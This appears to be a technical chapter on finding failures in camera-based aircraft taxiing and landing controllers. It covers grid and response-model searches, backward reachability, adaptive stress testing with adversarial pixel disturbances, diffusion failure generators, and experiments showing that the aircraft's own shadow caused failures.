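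In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues used Breach to test a camera-based system that finds the runway and guides a small aircraft down the last 800 m of its approach. They first gave the controller true measurements with error added to one quantity at a time, and increased the error until Breach found a case that broke a requirement. By this test, the system tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in sideways position, meaning only that Breach found no failure in five attempts at each error size. If one in five error patterns of a given size were dangerous, five random attempts would miss all of them about a third of the time. Breach's use of extreme cases probably improves those odds.

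The team then tested the system from a 21-by-21 grid of starting positions, offset by up to 10 m sideways and vertically from the ideal approach path. When the system used true positions, the landing met its requirements for sideways offsets from −6 to 7 m and vertical offsets from −9 to 8 m. When it used the camera instead, the ranges shrank to −4 to 6 m and −7 to 6 m, making the acceptable area about 40% smaller. Passes and failures also became mixed together near the edge of the area, which Shoouri and colleagues attribute to camera system errors that are hard to predict.

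### Mapping the boundary with a response model

A grid of 441 points is manageable for two parameters and three-second runs. With more parameters or slower runs, it makes sense to run most of the tests where the outcome is uncertain. NASA's SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI), which He and colleagues applied to ACT in 2021, does this with a response model, a statistical model fitted to finished runs that predicts the results of new ones.

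SYSAI's response model consists of many regression trees. Each tree divides the space of conditions into boxes using a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the aircraft starts left of the line and whether its nose points more than 5 degrees to the right. Within each box, a simple formula predicts the result. SYSAI adjusts the trees locally after each new run. Where the trees' predictions differ, the model's prediction is uncertain.

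SYSAI starts with a model of whatever runs are available and proposes new conditions to test. It favours conditions near the safety boundary, where the predicted largest distance from the centerline is close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 40 feet, and the model predicts 20 feet give or take 2 for one start, 39 give or take 6 for another and 90 give or take 10 for a third. The 39-foot start could lead to a distance on either side of the limit, so the tester will learn most about where the boundary lies by running that one. After enough runs, SYSAI fits geometric shapes to the regions, because a designer can do more with a simple shape than with thousands of points in many dimensions.

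Chen (2017) describes a common rule for this kind of search, which is to sample on the estimated boundary but not close to points already tested. Without the second condition, a search could use all its runs refining one short piece of the boundary.

In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu used SYSAI to vary ACT's starting position and heading. When the limit on distance from the centerline was 30 feet (about 9 m), almost every run failed. At 40 feet about half passed, and at 50 feet (about 15 m) all did. Taken at face value, these results mean the aircraft strayed between 9 and 15 m from the centerline in nearly every run, far beyond the 1.5 m that Boeing required of TaxiNet. With the 40-foot limit, starts to the left of the centerline succeeded much more often than starts to the right.

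Measuring the network's accuracy alone would not have produced such a map. He and Schumann compared two networks for ACT. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other was substantially wrong at larger distances on the other side. Both steered satisfactorily in closed-loop runs because the controller could tolerate those errors. A region where the network is inaccurate is a good place to look for failures, but the system may not fail there.

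### Maps of camera faults

He and colleagues also used SYSAI to explore camera faults. In one experiment, they varied image brightness and contrast, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In each run, the aircraft started from the same position with the same heading, and the network processed 1,500 consecutive images. ACT was very sensitive to both settings. Overexposed images led to large deviations. No straight line separated the good settings from the bad ones, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would describe the safe region poorly.

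In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left and ended up in the grass. One run failed because the engine ran out of fuel and the aircraft stayed where it was, which had nothing to do with the camera. A program that only reads scores can't tell this apart from a steering failure, so it helps to inspect the failed runs before counting them.

Another experiment simulated dirt or an insect on the lens by pasting a black square, 10 pixels on a side, onto the image. SYSAI moved the square around and recorded the largest deviation in each run. The square made little difference in most positions, but it made ACT perform drastically worse in a few, mainly near the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel. Unlike a passing shadow, dirt on the lens covers the same part of every image, so it can cause a lasting error that pushes the aircraft steadily to one side. These results apply only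 to a square of that size, and a larger one might well matter elsewhere in the image.

These maps show which parts of the lens matter, so a mechanic can check those parts before a flight and a designer can look for a camera position that keeps them clean.

### Computing the failing starts backwards

Chakraborty and Bansal work backwards from the failure, whereas the methods so far run the system forwards from a chosen start. They compute the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. They count the aircraft as having left the runway when it reaches 10 m from the centerline.

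A grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states, a little over a million in total, covered a 150 m stretch of runway. The states varied in sideways position (up to 11 m), heading (up to 28 degrees to either side) and distance along the runway. For each state, X-Plane rendered the camera image, the network estimated the position and heading, and the controller computed a steering command. The aircraft did not move in this step. The resulting table gives the steering command for each state.

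With this table, the motion equations give the state that follows from each starting state. Each state also has a margin, 10 m minus its distance from the centerline, which is negative once the aircraft is off the runway. The value V of a state is the smallest margin along the path that begins there, so

V(state) = the smaller of the state's own margin and V(next state)

This is the same idea as the robustness score for "always", with 10 m in place of 1.5 m. Suppose state A has a margin of 3 m. The steering command there leads to state B, with a margin of 1 m, and then to state C, half a metre off the runway, with a margin of −0.5 m. Working backwards, C has a value of −0.5, so B does too, and so does A. State A therefore belongs to the failure set, although the aircraft is still 3 m from the edge. (Chakraborty and Bansal solve a continuous version of this, known as a Hamilton-Jacobi equation.)

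The method is efficient because it reuses images. A forward simulation renders a new image at every step of every run, whereas the grid needs one image per state, however many paths pass through or near it. The whole computation took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid state, at six seconds each, would have taken 67.5 days. (They put the number of states at about 100,000, but 67.5 days is enough for nearly a million runs, which fits the size of the grid.)

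This comparison somewhat favors the method, since a tester who wants a counterexample doesn't need a million runs. Finding one side-marking failure takes 145 random runs, which at six seconds each is less than 15 minutes. In 6.5 hours, random sampling would find about 27 such failures. The backward computation adds the shape of the region. The side-marking failure appeared as an unusually large patch of failing states 110 m along the runway, to the right of the centerline. That gave the researchers a reason to look more closely, which 27 cases scattered among many other failures might not have done.

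They also computed the failure set for an ideal network that always estimates the position and heading correctly. This set was smaller and lay within the first one. It contained the starts from which the controller fails even with perfect information, mostly close to the runway edge with the nose pointing outward. The camera and the network caused the failures from the other failing starts in the first set, most of which were also near the edges.

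The ideal set was symmetrical, but the actual one was larger to the right of the centerline. SYSAI found the same asymmetry in ACT, which also has its camera on the right wing. Two different methods found it in two similar systems, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of either search.

At 9 pm, the failing region at 110 m was smaller than in the morning because the misleading marking was no longer visible to the network. But at 190 m, a failing region near the left edge of the runway grew. The overall failure rates for night and morning could have been about equal, which would have hidden both changes.

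### The cost of adding conditions

Every new parameter multiplies the size of a grid. With one more parameter of 101 values, 6.5 hours would become 27 days, and with two such parameters, about seven and a half years. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, therefore replaced the table of values with a neural network trained to satisfy the same equation. They used about a million sampled states, under clear and overcast skies, in the morning, in the evening and at night.

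This took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. The saving is modest because there were only six combinations of weather and time, though Chakraborty and colleagues expect it to grow with the number of parameters. They treated each of five runways separately because training a single model for all of them was unstable. On the runway they describe in detail, the failure sets for clear and overcast mornings were very similar. The network they tested begins by reducing and averaging the image, which removes much of the difference between the two skies.

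If training is incomplete, a learned failure set can omit some failing starts, especially near its boundary, so a tester should simulate some runs from starts classified as barely safe. The set covers only failures within 10 seconds, so an aircraft starting outside it should stay on the runway for that long, or about 50 m. Both versions of the method also use simplified motion equations, so a run in the full simulator is better evidence that a particular start fails.

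### How a search can mislead

A search that favours failures tends to concentrate on the worst failure region. Suppose a cross-entropy search begins with equal numbers of tests in two regions, and the system fails in 80% of runs in one and 40% in the other. If each round allocates tests in proportion to the previous round's failures, without averaging in the earlier allocation, the ratio of tests in the worse region to tests in the other doubles every round. After five rounds, 97% of the tests are in the worse region and only 3% are in the other, even though a 40% failure rate is also unsafe.

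The distribution learned by Fremont and colleagues had partly concentrated on a few regions. Seven of the ten 200 m bins shared about 1% of the probability, so another 1,200 runs would have included only about 12 tests in those seven bins combined. Hundreds of counterexamples from such a search may all be the same failure. Reserving some of the runs, perhaps a fifth, for uniform sampling ensures that the other regions are still tested. The team can also exclude a region once they understand it and restart the search.

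Any of these methods can easily miss a narrow region. Suppose a marking causes a failure only if the aircraft starts within a particular 5 m of the 2,000 m runway, a particular 1 m of the 16 m sideways range and a particular 2 degrees of the 60-degree range of headings. About five starts in a million meet all three conditions. A random search needs about 190,000 runs on average to find one, and has a 2% chance of finding one in 4,000 runs. An optimiser does no better if the scores around the region don't help locate it.

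Chakraborty and Bansal's grid would have about 50 points inside such a region, provided the region lay within the 150 m of runway that the grid covers. A fine grid is therefore worth the computation when there are only about three parameters and the tester suspects small, isolated failures.

Maps can also mislead because plotting software usually interpolates between runs, showing results for conditions that nobody tested. Suppose a failure region spans 1,350 to 1,500 m, like the one at the runway intersection, and a run started at 1,300 m scores +1 while one started at 1,400 m scores −32. A straight line between the two scores crosses zero at 1,303 m, so the map marks almost 50 m of good runway as failing. If the tester had started the runs at 1,300 m and 1,550 m instead, both scores would be positive and the map would not show the failure region at all.

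He and colleagues acknowledge that the irregular outline of their brightness and contrast map is an artifact of interpolation, so its small bumps and corners are not evidence about the camera. Sampling more points near the boundary reduces the problem but doesn't show how accurate the map is. Existing methods that refine a boundary by sampling where the model is uncertain don't guarantee how close the estimate is to the true boundary, as Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025) point out in *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions*.

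In some cases, as in the landing study, there is no sharp boundary between passing and failing conditions, and drawing a single line on a map overstates the certainty of the results. Repeating runs near the transition and plotting the share that fail is more accurate, though it leaves fewer runs for the rest of the map.

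## Searching for image disturbances that steer the aircraft off the runway

Searches over weather and position fix the conditions for the whole run. A disturbance of the camera image can change every second, and its effect depends on where earlier disturbances have moved the aircraft. Julian and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search for whole sequences of disturbances. In this method, a learning program picks a disturbance, the simulator moves the aircraft, and the program picks the next one. The program earns the most reward for reaching a failure through a likely sequence.

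### Rewarding likely failures

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. They looked for the most likely failure rather than the one with the lowest robustness score, because a search can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Engineers learn little about the system from such a case, so the search needs a model of how likely each disturbance is.

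For taxiing, Julian and colleagues used this reward at each step:

R = 0, if the aircraft is more than 10 m from the centerline (a failure)

R = log p(a), if the run continues, where p(a) is the likelihood of the disturbance a

R = −α − β × Dist, if the run ends without a failure, where Dist measures how far the aircraft was from failing

A run ends without a failure once the aircraft has rolled 200 m along the runway. The reward uses the logarithm of each step's likelihood because the learner adds up its rewards, whereas the likelihood of a run is the product of the likelihoods of its independent steps. The sum of the logarithms equals the logarithm of that product, so the run with the highest total is also the most likely one.

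The constants α and β are very large, so that the learner looks first for a failure and then for a likely one. Suppose α is 10,000 and β is 1,000 per metre. A run that ends 4 m from the centerline is 6 m short of failing and receives a penalty of 16,000, while one that ends at 8 m receives a penalty of 12,000. The learner therefore gains by moving the aircraft farther from the centerline. A failing run has no such penalty, and its total might be −126, so once the learner has found a failure, it can improve only by using smaller or fewer disturbances.

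### From 128 pixels to one number

The network's input image has 128 pixels. Even if each pixel's value could only go up or down by a fixed amount, a single image would have 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible disturbances, too many for any learner to try a useful share of them.

Julian and colleagues let the learner choose only one number, δ, whose size is the most any pixel may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a δ of 0.028 is about 7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image. A separate program then finds the disturbance within that limit that most increases the rudder command if δ is positive, which turns the aircraft left, or most decreases it if δ is negative.

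The separate program is Marabou, a verifier, or tool for proving statements about neural networks. It is normally used to check local robustness. Here, it checks whether a disturbance of at most δ per pixel can raise the rudder command by at least ε, and returns either an example or a proof that none exists. Finding the largest possible ε takes several such checks, and Julian and colleagues ran ten at a time.

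Suppose the largest increase is between 0 and 0.33. The first ten questions test increases of 0.03, 0.06 and so on up to 0.30. If Marabou finds an example for 0.12 but proves that 0.15 is impossible, the next ten questions divide the range between those two values. The remaining range is 0.0027 wide, below the 0.003 at which Julian and colleagues stopped. In their steering formula, 0.003 of rudder corresponds to a position error of 0.2 m, so the disturbance they get is close to the strongest one.

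This shortcut only makes the search less precise. The image affects the aircraft only through the rudder command, and the likelihood depends only on δ, so the smallest δ that can produce a given rudder change is also the most likely way to produce it. Precision is lost because the search chooses from a short list of values of δ. With two options, the list contains only the largest permitted change in each direction.

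To check that the verifier, Marabou, was worth using, Julian and colleagues replaced it with random sampling. At each step they drew 5,000 random disturbances, which took about as long as running Marabou, and kept the one with the largest effect. With changes of up to 0.035 per pixel, the aircraft never went more than 5 m from the centerline. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out. If a network gave all 128 pixels equal weight, the best of 5,000 uniformly random disturbances would have about a fifth of the greatest possible effect.

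### Tree search and deep Q-learning

Julian and colleagues tried two learners. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible runs from one starting state, here near the centerline, with a branch for each disturbance it has tried. At each point it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

Q is the average total reward after that choice, N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the search has made this choice, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for choices the search has tried less often. After 100 visits, it is three times as large for a choice tried 10 times as for one tried 90 times. When the search adds a branch, it estimates the branch's value by simulating the rest of the run with a simple default rule.

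Deep Q-learning instead trains another neural network to predict the total reward of each disturbance in any state. This took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 hours for tree search, but it produces a rule for choosing disturbances from any starting position, while the tree covers only one.

| Search | Options per step | Largest pixel change | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
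| Tree | 2 | 0.020 | none found | – |
| Tree | 2 | 0.027 | none found | – |
| Tree | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| Tree | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| Tree | 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −215.9 |
| Tree | 4 | 0.035 | 35 | −213.9 |
| Tree | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |
| Deep Q | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | −197.2 |
| Deep Q | 4 | 0.035 | 39 | −252.9 |
| Deep Q | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | −166.7 |

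The camera supplies one image per second, so the failure at 0.028 takes 26 seconds, during which the aircraft rolls about 130 m. The search found no failure at 0.027, but that doesn't make 0.028 a safety threshold. The tree started from one place on the runway, and a different start might have led to a failure at 0.027 or below.

### How likely the failures are

Julian and colleagues treat δ as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. The values in their table fit a standard deviation of 0.01. That number is an inference, but it reproduces every two-option result. Each step then adds

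−0.919 − ½ (δ / 0.01)²

to the log-likelihood. For a δ of 0.028 this is −0.919 − 3.92 = −4.839, and 26 such steps give −125.8. For 0.040 it is −8.919, and 11 steps give −98.1. The failure with the stronger disturbances is the more likely one because it needs fewer than half as many.

Neither is likely in the everyday sense. In the 26-step failure, the disturbance at every step is 2.8 standard deviations from zero. A disturbance at least that large occurs about once in 200 steps, and the probability of 26 in a row is below 10^−59. The other failures with two options need even larger disturbances at every step.

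These tiny probabilities depend heavily on the assumption that each image's disturbance is independent of the last. Dirt on the lens or a long shadow affects many images in a row, so counting each image separately makes a lasting disturbance look far rarer than it is. The probability also depends only on the largest pixel change, so changing one pixel by 0.028 is treated as just as likely as changing all 128 by that amount.

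Comparisons between runs of different lengths also depend on how the likelihood is calculated. The formula that Julian and colleagues print includes a factor of one over the standard deviation, which their table appears to leave out. With a standard deviation of 0.01, this factor would add 4.6 to the score at every step. The 26-step failure would then score −6.1 and the 11-step failure −47.5, which reverses their order. The order can change because the height of a normal curve is a probability density, which depends on the unit of measurement. Leaving the factor out is equivalent to measuring δ in standard deviations. This seems the better choice, because with the factor included, small disturbances would earn a positive reward and the learner could gain by prolonging the run.

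The table also shows that the method aims for the most likely failure but doesn't always find it. With six options and a limit of 0.035, the search could choose disturbances of 0.007, 0.021 or 0.035 in either direction, so it could have returned the 21-step failure from the two-option search, which had a total of −147.9. Instead, it returned a 46-step failure with a total of −249.5. The totals imply that at least 30 of those 46 disturbances were at full strength, compared with 21 in the shorter failure, so the longer failure is less likely whatever the unit.

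The size of the tree is probably the reason. Two options give about two million sequences of 21 steps, while six give about 2 × 10^16. Deep Q-learning did better with six options, but it didn't match −147.9 either.

### A turn to the right, then off to the left

With a limit of 0.040, the search could push the aircraft off the left side of the runway by turning it left at every step. At 0.035, this was no longer enough, and the search found a less obvious sequence that turned the aircraft right first, then sharply left and off the runway.

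The controller probably contributes to this failure. When the aircraft is to the right of the centerline, the controller steers left to correct it. A disturbance that also turns the aircraft left adds to the correction, so the aircraft crosses the line at a steeper angle than the disturbance could have produced if the aircraft had started on the line. With six options, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centerline until it swung far enough to leave the runway. A tester who tried only a constant push to one side, usually a sensible first guess, would have missed both failures.

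*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a similar weakness, but considers the worst possible errors in the network's estimates instead of in the pixels. A taxiing controller that reacts too strongly to its estimated position can over-correct when that estimate is wrong and steer the aircraft off the runway.

Julian and colleagues then looked at the disturbed images from the 21-step failure. At 14 and 15 seconds, the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between painted dashes, and the disturbances changed the rudder command much more than they had before. This suggested that the network was more sensitive to disturbances in the gaps. To test this, they repeated the learned disturbances from different starting points along the runway, which shifted the crossing relative to the dashes. The aircraft reached the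 runway's edge when it crossed between dashes but stayed on the runway otherwise.

That is good evidence for this network and this failure, because the outcome changed when the repeat runs changed where the aircraft crossed. Julian and colleagues also concluded that the network relies on the lines along the runway edges, but the evidence for this is weaker. They reconstructed full-size images from the disturbed ones, and in these the edge lines had darkened until they were hard to see. But many different full-size images shrink to the same 128 pixels, and the researchers had to pick one by adjusting the brightness of the original.

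### Is pixel noise realistic?

The 0.028 threshold applies to disturbances that a verifier computed to do the most harm to one particular network, so it doesn't measure how much natural noise the aircraft can tolerate. Random noise of 0.035 had much less effect. On a real runway, the disturbances come from puddles, skid marks, glare and dirt, and a large skid mark could change some pixels by far more than 0.035.

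Still, small changes to the 128-pixel image can have ordinary causes. Each pixel averages the 16 brightest points in its box, so one white fleck that is 0.45 brighter than the point it displaces raises the pixel by 0.028. Darkening a pixel by the same amount is harder, because most of the bright points have to become darker. The size of the changes is therefore realistic, but it is unrealistic for the right pixels to keep changing in the right direction, second after second.

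The method is easier to defend as a way to find weak points. The gaps between the dashes exist on the real runway, so an engineer can test them with realistic disturbances, such as a puddle or tire mark in a gap. Julian and colleagues proposed skid marks and puddles as the next step. Running the test in closed loop also matters, since *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that a camera disturbance's effect on a model's output was only a limited guide to how the vehicle then behaved.

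A tester who used only pixel noise or only unaltered simulator images would have missed some weak points. Chakraborty and Bansal used unaltered images, so each of their failures is at least a scene that X-Plane can produce. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded from such images that well-lit runway markings can cause failures, whereas the pixel search seems to have worked by making markings fainter.

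Coordinated pixel changes are a realistic concern if someone is attacking the system. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, steered a simulated taxiing aircraft off the runway with changes of at most 0.021 per pixel. They used the network's gradients to find changes that moved its position estimate towards a false position. This figure is lower than 0.028, but the two aren't comparable because the controller was different and the attacker could alter ten images per second instead of one. They also built a safety filter that calculates which positions are possible given the permitted pixel changes, and overrides the steering if it could take the aircraft off the runway from any of those positions. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway, but it requires the maximum size of the pixel changes to be known in advance.

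### Learned generators of failures

Adaptive stress testing is still used, for instance on ships' control systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Its main weakness is that it tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Newer methods train a generator to produce many different failing sequences.

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. Their method, DiFS, works in rounds like the cross-entropy method, but retrains the diffusion model on the worst runs instead of adjusting a simple distribution. The model also takes a robustness score as an input, so the tester can request sequences that end in failure.

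They measured coverage, the share of known failures that have a generated failure close by. On a simulated lunar lander, 91% of the runs from adaptive stress testing failed, but they covered only 3% of the known failures. With DiFS, 67% of the runs failed and coverage was 88%. The lander's failures fell into two groups. In each, a constant error in the observed position and tilt apparently made the lander drift, much as a constant bias does to a taxiing aircraft.

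DiFS assumes a fixed starting state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit for a car at a four-way intersection. In the hardest of its four scenarios, 707 million random simulations had produced only 1,028 collisions. About 21% of the disturbances generated by the diffusion model led to a collision, while the cross-entropy method found none. In another scenario, the model covered only 43% of the known failures, compared with 24% for the cross-entropy method. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) showed in simulation that a smaller, faster version of such a generator can run inside a car's planner.

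*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a diffusion model of ordinary runs and shifts it towards failure. It multiplies the probability of each run by e^(kS), where S is a learned score that should be higher for runs closer to failure and k sets the strength of the shift. With k = 1, a run that scores 3 becomes about 20 times as common relative to one that scores 0. The shift helps only if the score ranks failures above safe runs. The method needs computationally intensive simulations only to train the score.

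The most demanding comparison so far used a commercial self-driving truck. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) added errors to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in ahead. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs. With adaptive stress testing it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs, and with DiFS in 3.1%. But the DiFS crashes were more varied and much more likely to occur, with an average log-likelihood of −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine DiFS crashes unavoidable, leaving five that they could blame on the planner.

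In their tuning runs, raising the penalty α from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the share of runs that crashed from 72% to 96%, but lowered the average log-likelihood from −2,124 to −5,360. With a larger penalty, the learner causes failures more often, but they tend to be less likely ones, so a tester who wants likely failures should try several values.

These generators handle a few measurements per step, such as the position and speed of another vehicle, rather than camera images. A 26-step taxiing run has 3,328 pixel values, nearly three times as many as in the largest problem that Delecki and colleagues tried. If Marabou chose the pixels, a generator would have to produce only 26 values of δ, which is well within what it can handle.

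## Finding the cause of a failure: shadows, light and markings

A counterexample gives the conditions under which the aircraft broke the requirement, but not the reason. An engineer who knows only that runs at 2:30 pm tend to fail cannot tell whether to add training images, adjust the camera or avoid taxiing in the afternoon. To find the causes of failures, Fremont and colleagues (2020) plotted the scores against each test condition, compared camera images from good and bad conditions, and formed a hypothesis from the differences. They then changed only the suspected factor in the simulator and repeated the runs. Boeing had not yet told them which images it had used for training, so they could not look for failures in conditions they knew had few training images.

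### Which component is at fault

It makes sense to find the faulty component first, because faults in the controller and the network need different investigations. The tester can repeat failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. If a run still fails, the fault is probably in the controller or the test itself. All of TaxiNet's failed runs passed when repeated this way, so the network was at fault. Fremont and colleagues describe this step last, but it does not depend on the others.

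The same swap can give more detail if a tester corrects only the position estimate or only the heading estimate, since a lasting error in either one can push the aircraft off the line. Correcting both estimates only from a chosen time onwards would show how long the network can be wrong before the aircraft can no longer recover in time.

ACT's controller tolerated clear biases, and a more tolerant controller might have prevented some of TaxiNet's failures too, so the swap doesn't show that the network has to be nearly perfect.

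### What the plots showed

VerifAI can sort failed runs into groups automatically, but with only six conditions, Fremont and colleagues could see the patterns by plotting the scores. For time of day, they plotted each run as a dot and drew a line through the median score for each half hour. The network consistently failed to follow the centerline in the early morning, but almost every run in the late morning passed. Scores were fairly even along the runway except around the crossing. Some runs failed at times and places where the network usually did well, and the team traced these failures to other factors, such as starting at an extreme angle or far from the centerline.

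The effect of clouds was harder to interpret because performance was worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky at 8 am, but better at 2 pm. Under a clear sky, performance also rose and fell irregularly over the day.

A plot against one condition pools runs across all the others, so it can hide a cause that acts only in combination. Only about a ninth of the runs had a clear sky, so a problem limited to clear afternoons would barely move the median for all skies. Plotting each cloud type separately reveals such a problem but leaves few runs per plot. The roughly 440 clear-sky runs covered 24 half-hours, which leaves about 18 runs for each point on the line, all with different starting positions and headings. The median of 18 such runs can easily jump by chance, so the irregular line was a reason to investigate but not yet evidence of a cause.

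### The shadow experiment

The network performed poorly under clear skies between 2 and 3 pm, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. It did very well at noon, the brightest time of day, so strong light was not the problem. The team compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud. This pattern suggested that the shadow was causing the poor results.

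If the tests took place on runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, as Chakraborty and Bansal's did, the runway's direction and the sun's position explain the timing. Runway 04 points roughly northeast. At noon the sun is in the south, so the shadow falls to the north, to the aircraft's left. By mid-afternoon the sun is in the southwest, behind the aircraft, and the shadow falls ahead of it, where the camera is pointing.

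To test the hypothesis, Fremont and colleagues used the Halton-spaced times mentioned earlier, with a clear sky and a fixed starting position. They ran the tests once with shadows and once with X-Plane's shadow rendering switched off. The scores fluctuated strongly throughout the afternoon when shadows were on, and the fluctuations disappeared without them.

| Sky and time | Light | Aircraft's shadow in the image | Performance |
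|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | brightest | not yet | very good |
| Clear, 2–3 pm | bright | strong | poor |
| Dark cloud, 2 pm | dimmer | faint | much better than under a clear sky |
| Clear, afternoon, shadows off | bright | none | steady |

The first three rows make brightness an unlikely cause, but they don't show whether the failure comes from the shadow or from something else about a sunny afternoon, such as the direction of the light. The last row settles this, because switching off the shadows doesn't change the sun's position.

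A shadow can do more harm than its size suggests because it can cause a lasting error, much as dirt on the lens does. The sun moves only about an eighth of a degree in a 30-second run, so the shadow stays in the same part of every image as long as the aircraft keeps its heading. The shadow's position in the image probably also explains why the scores rose and fell instead of staying low all afternoon, since the simulated dirt did serious harm in only a few places on ACT's lens.

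The switch removes every shadow in the scene, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the aircraft's own shadow, though on an open runway that is usually the only large one nearby. The team also used only one starting position. Shadows cause failures from there, but the experiment doesn't establish how many of the clear-afternoon failures in the main campaign they caused. Repeating those failed runs with shadows off would give that number.

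### Why time of day cannot name the cause

The brightness of the scene, the position of the sun, and the length and direction of shadows all change with the time of day. Factors that change together are confounded, which means you can't tell from the data which of them matters.

In NASA's work on ACT, He and colleagues plotted the share of successful runs against time of day in clear weather, counting a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet (about 12 m) of the centerline. Success was high from about 9 am to 1 pm and then fell sharply. They attribute the fall to the shadow of part of the wing, which enters the camera's view of the runway after 1 pm, and the lower success before 9 am to darker images. The network had been trained under the 9 am condition.

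Their explanation is plausible, and the timing agrees well with the TaxiNet result. But they infer it from what else happens at 1 pm, and by then the sun's direction has also changed and the time is four hours from the training condition. Without the TaxiNet experiment, a reader could reasonably suspect any of these as the cause.

The two results may also be less independent than they seem, because ACT and TaxiNet are probably names for one family of Boeing networks. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) refer to what appears to be their earlier study of ACT as work on TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. The versions do differ in their internal design.

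On a real airfield, where a tester can't switch off shadows, one way to separate the factors is to taxi in the opposite direction. At 2:30 pm the aircraft's shadow would then fall behind it, so the failures should stop if the shadow is causing them. This test is less conclusive than switching off shadows because the camera would face the sun, and glare may affect its images. The test still shows why a rule such as "no taxiing after 1 pm" would be a poor safety limit, since the danger depends on the runway's direction and the season as well as the time of day.

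### Why a shadow might mislead the network

The on/off test shows that shadows caused the failures, but not why the network reacts to them. There are at least three possible explanations.

The training images may have contained no such shadows. In that case, the network would not have learned to ignore them, and its estimate for an image with a shadow could be almost anything. Alternatively, the network may have learned a spurious correlation, a link between the shadow and the right answer that held in the training data but not in operation. The shadow may also hide information the network needs, which more training could not recover.

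Lost information is the least likely of these explanations for the failures caused by the shadow. The failing images were bright and clear, and a network that Fremont and colleagues later retrained on more varied images performed consistently throughout the day, so the images must have contained enough information to steer by.

At any given moment the sun's direction is fixed, so when the aircraft turns one degree, its shadow turns one degree the other way relative to the nose. If all the training images with shadows came from the same time of day, the network could learn a spurious correlation between the shadow's angle and the heading error. An hour later the sun would have moved by about 15 degrees, and the network's heading estimate would be wrong by roughly that much. With the small networks' steering law, a heading bias of just over 2.5 degrees is enough to break Boeing's 1.5 m requirement,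 and the sun moves that far in about ten minutes.

For ACT, it seems unlikely that the network learned to judge its heading from the shadow's direction at 9 am. If it had, its heading estimates would have been wrong by about 60 degrees at 1 pm. Even with the generous 40-foot limit, it should have begun to fail within an hour or two, but success stayed high for four hours. An unfamiliar shadow that first appears in the image after 1 pm fits the results better.

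It is unclear whether TaxiNet used the shadow to find its heading. Fremont and colleagues do not say what light conditions Boeing's training images covered. In their experiment, the network's steering became steady when the shadow was removed. It should have become worse if the network depended on the shadow, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the network could have used the shadow when there was one and the painted markings when there wasn't.

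An engineer with access to the training images could count how many show the aircraft's shadow. If none do, the network can't have learned a link between the shadow and the heading. If some do, the engineer can measure how closely the shadow's position follows the true heading in those images.

The next step would be to move only the shadow in one image, leaving the aircraft and the light unchanged. If the network uses the shadow to estimate heading, its estimate should change steadily as the shadow moves, in the direction predicted by the relationship between shadow and heading in the training images. If the network fails only because the shadow is unfamiliar, its errors should show no such pattern, and a dark patch of another shape should cause errors of similar size.

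Training three new networks would give stronger evidence. The first would train on images without shadows, the second on images with shadows from a single hour, so that their position reveals the aircraft's heading, and the third on images with the same number of shadows from random hours. The engineer would then test all three on images with shadows from random hours. If unfamiliarity is enough to cause the failures, the network that never saw a shadow should fail. If learning to use shadows as a compass is enough, the network trained on a single hour should fail, with errors that vary with the shadow's position, while the one trained on random hours does well. The engineer can then compare the original network's errors with both patterns. Training several copies of each new network would guard against chance differences between networks.

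The repair depends on which explanation is right. If the network fails because shadows are unfamiliar, training it on almost any images with shadows should help. If it uses shadows to estimate the aircraft's heading, more images from the same hour would only strengthen that reliance, so the new images have to come from many different hours.

### Missing markings and dim light

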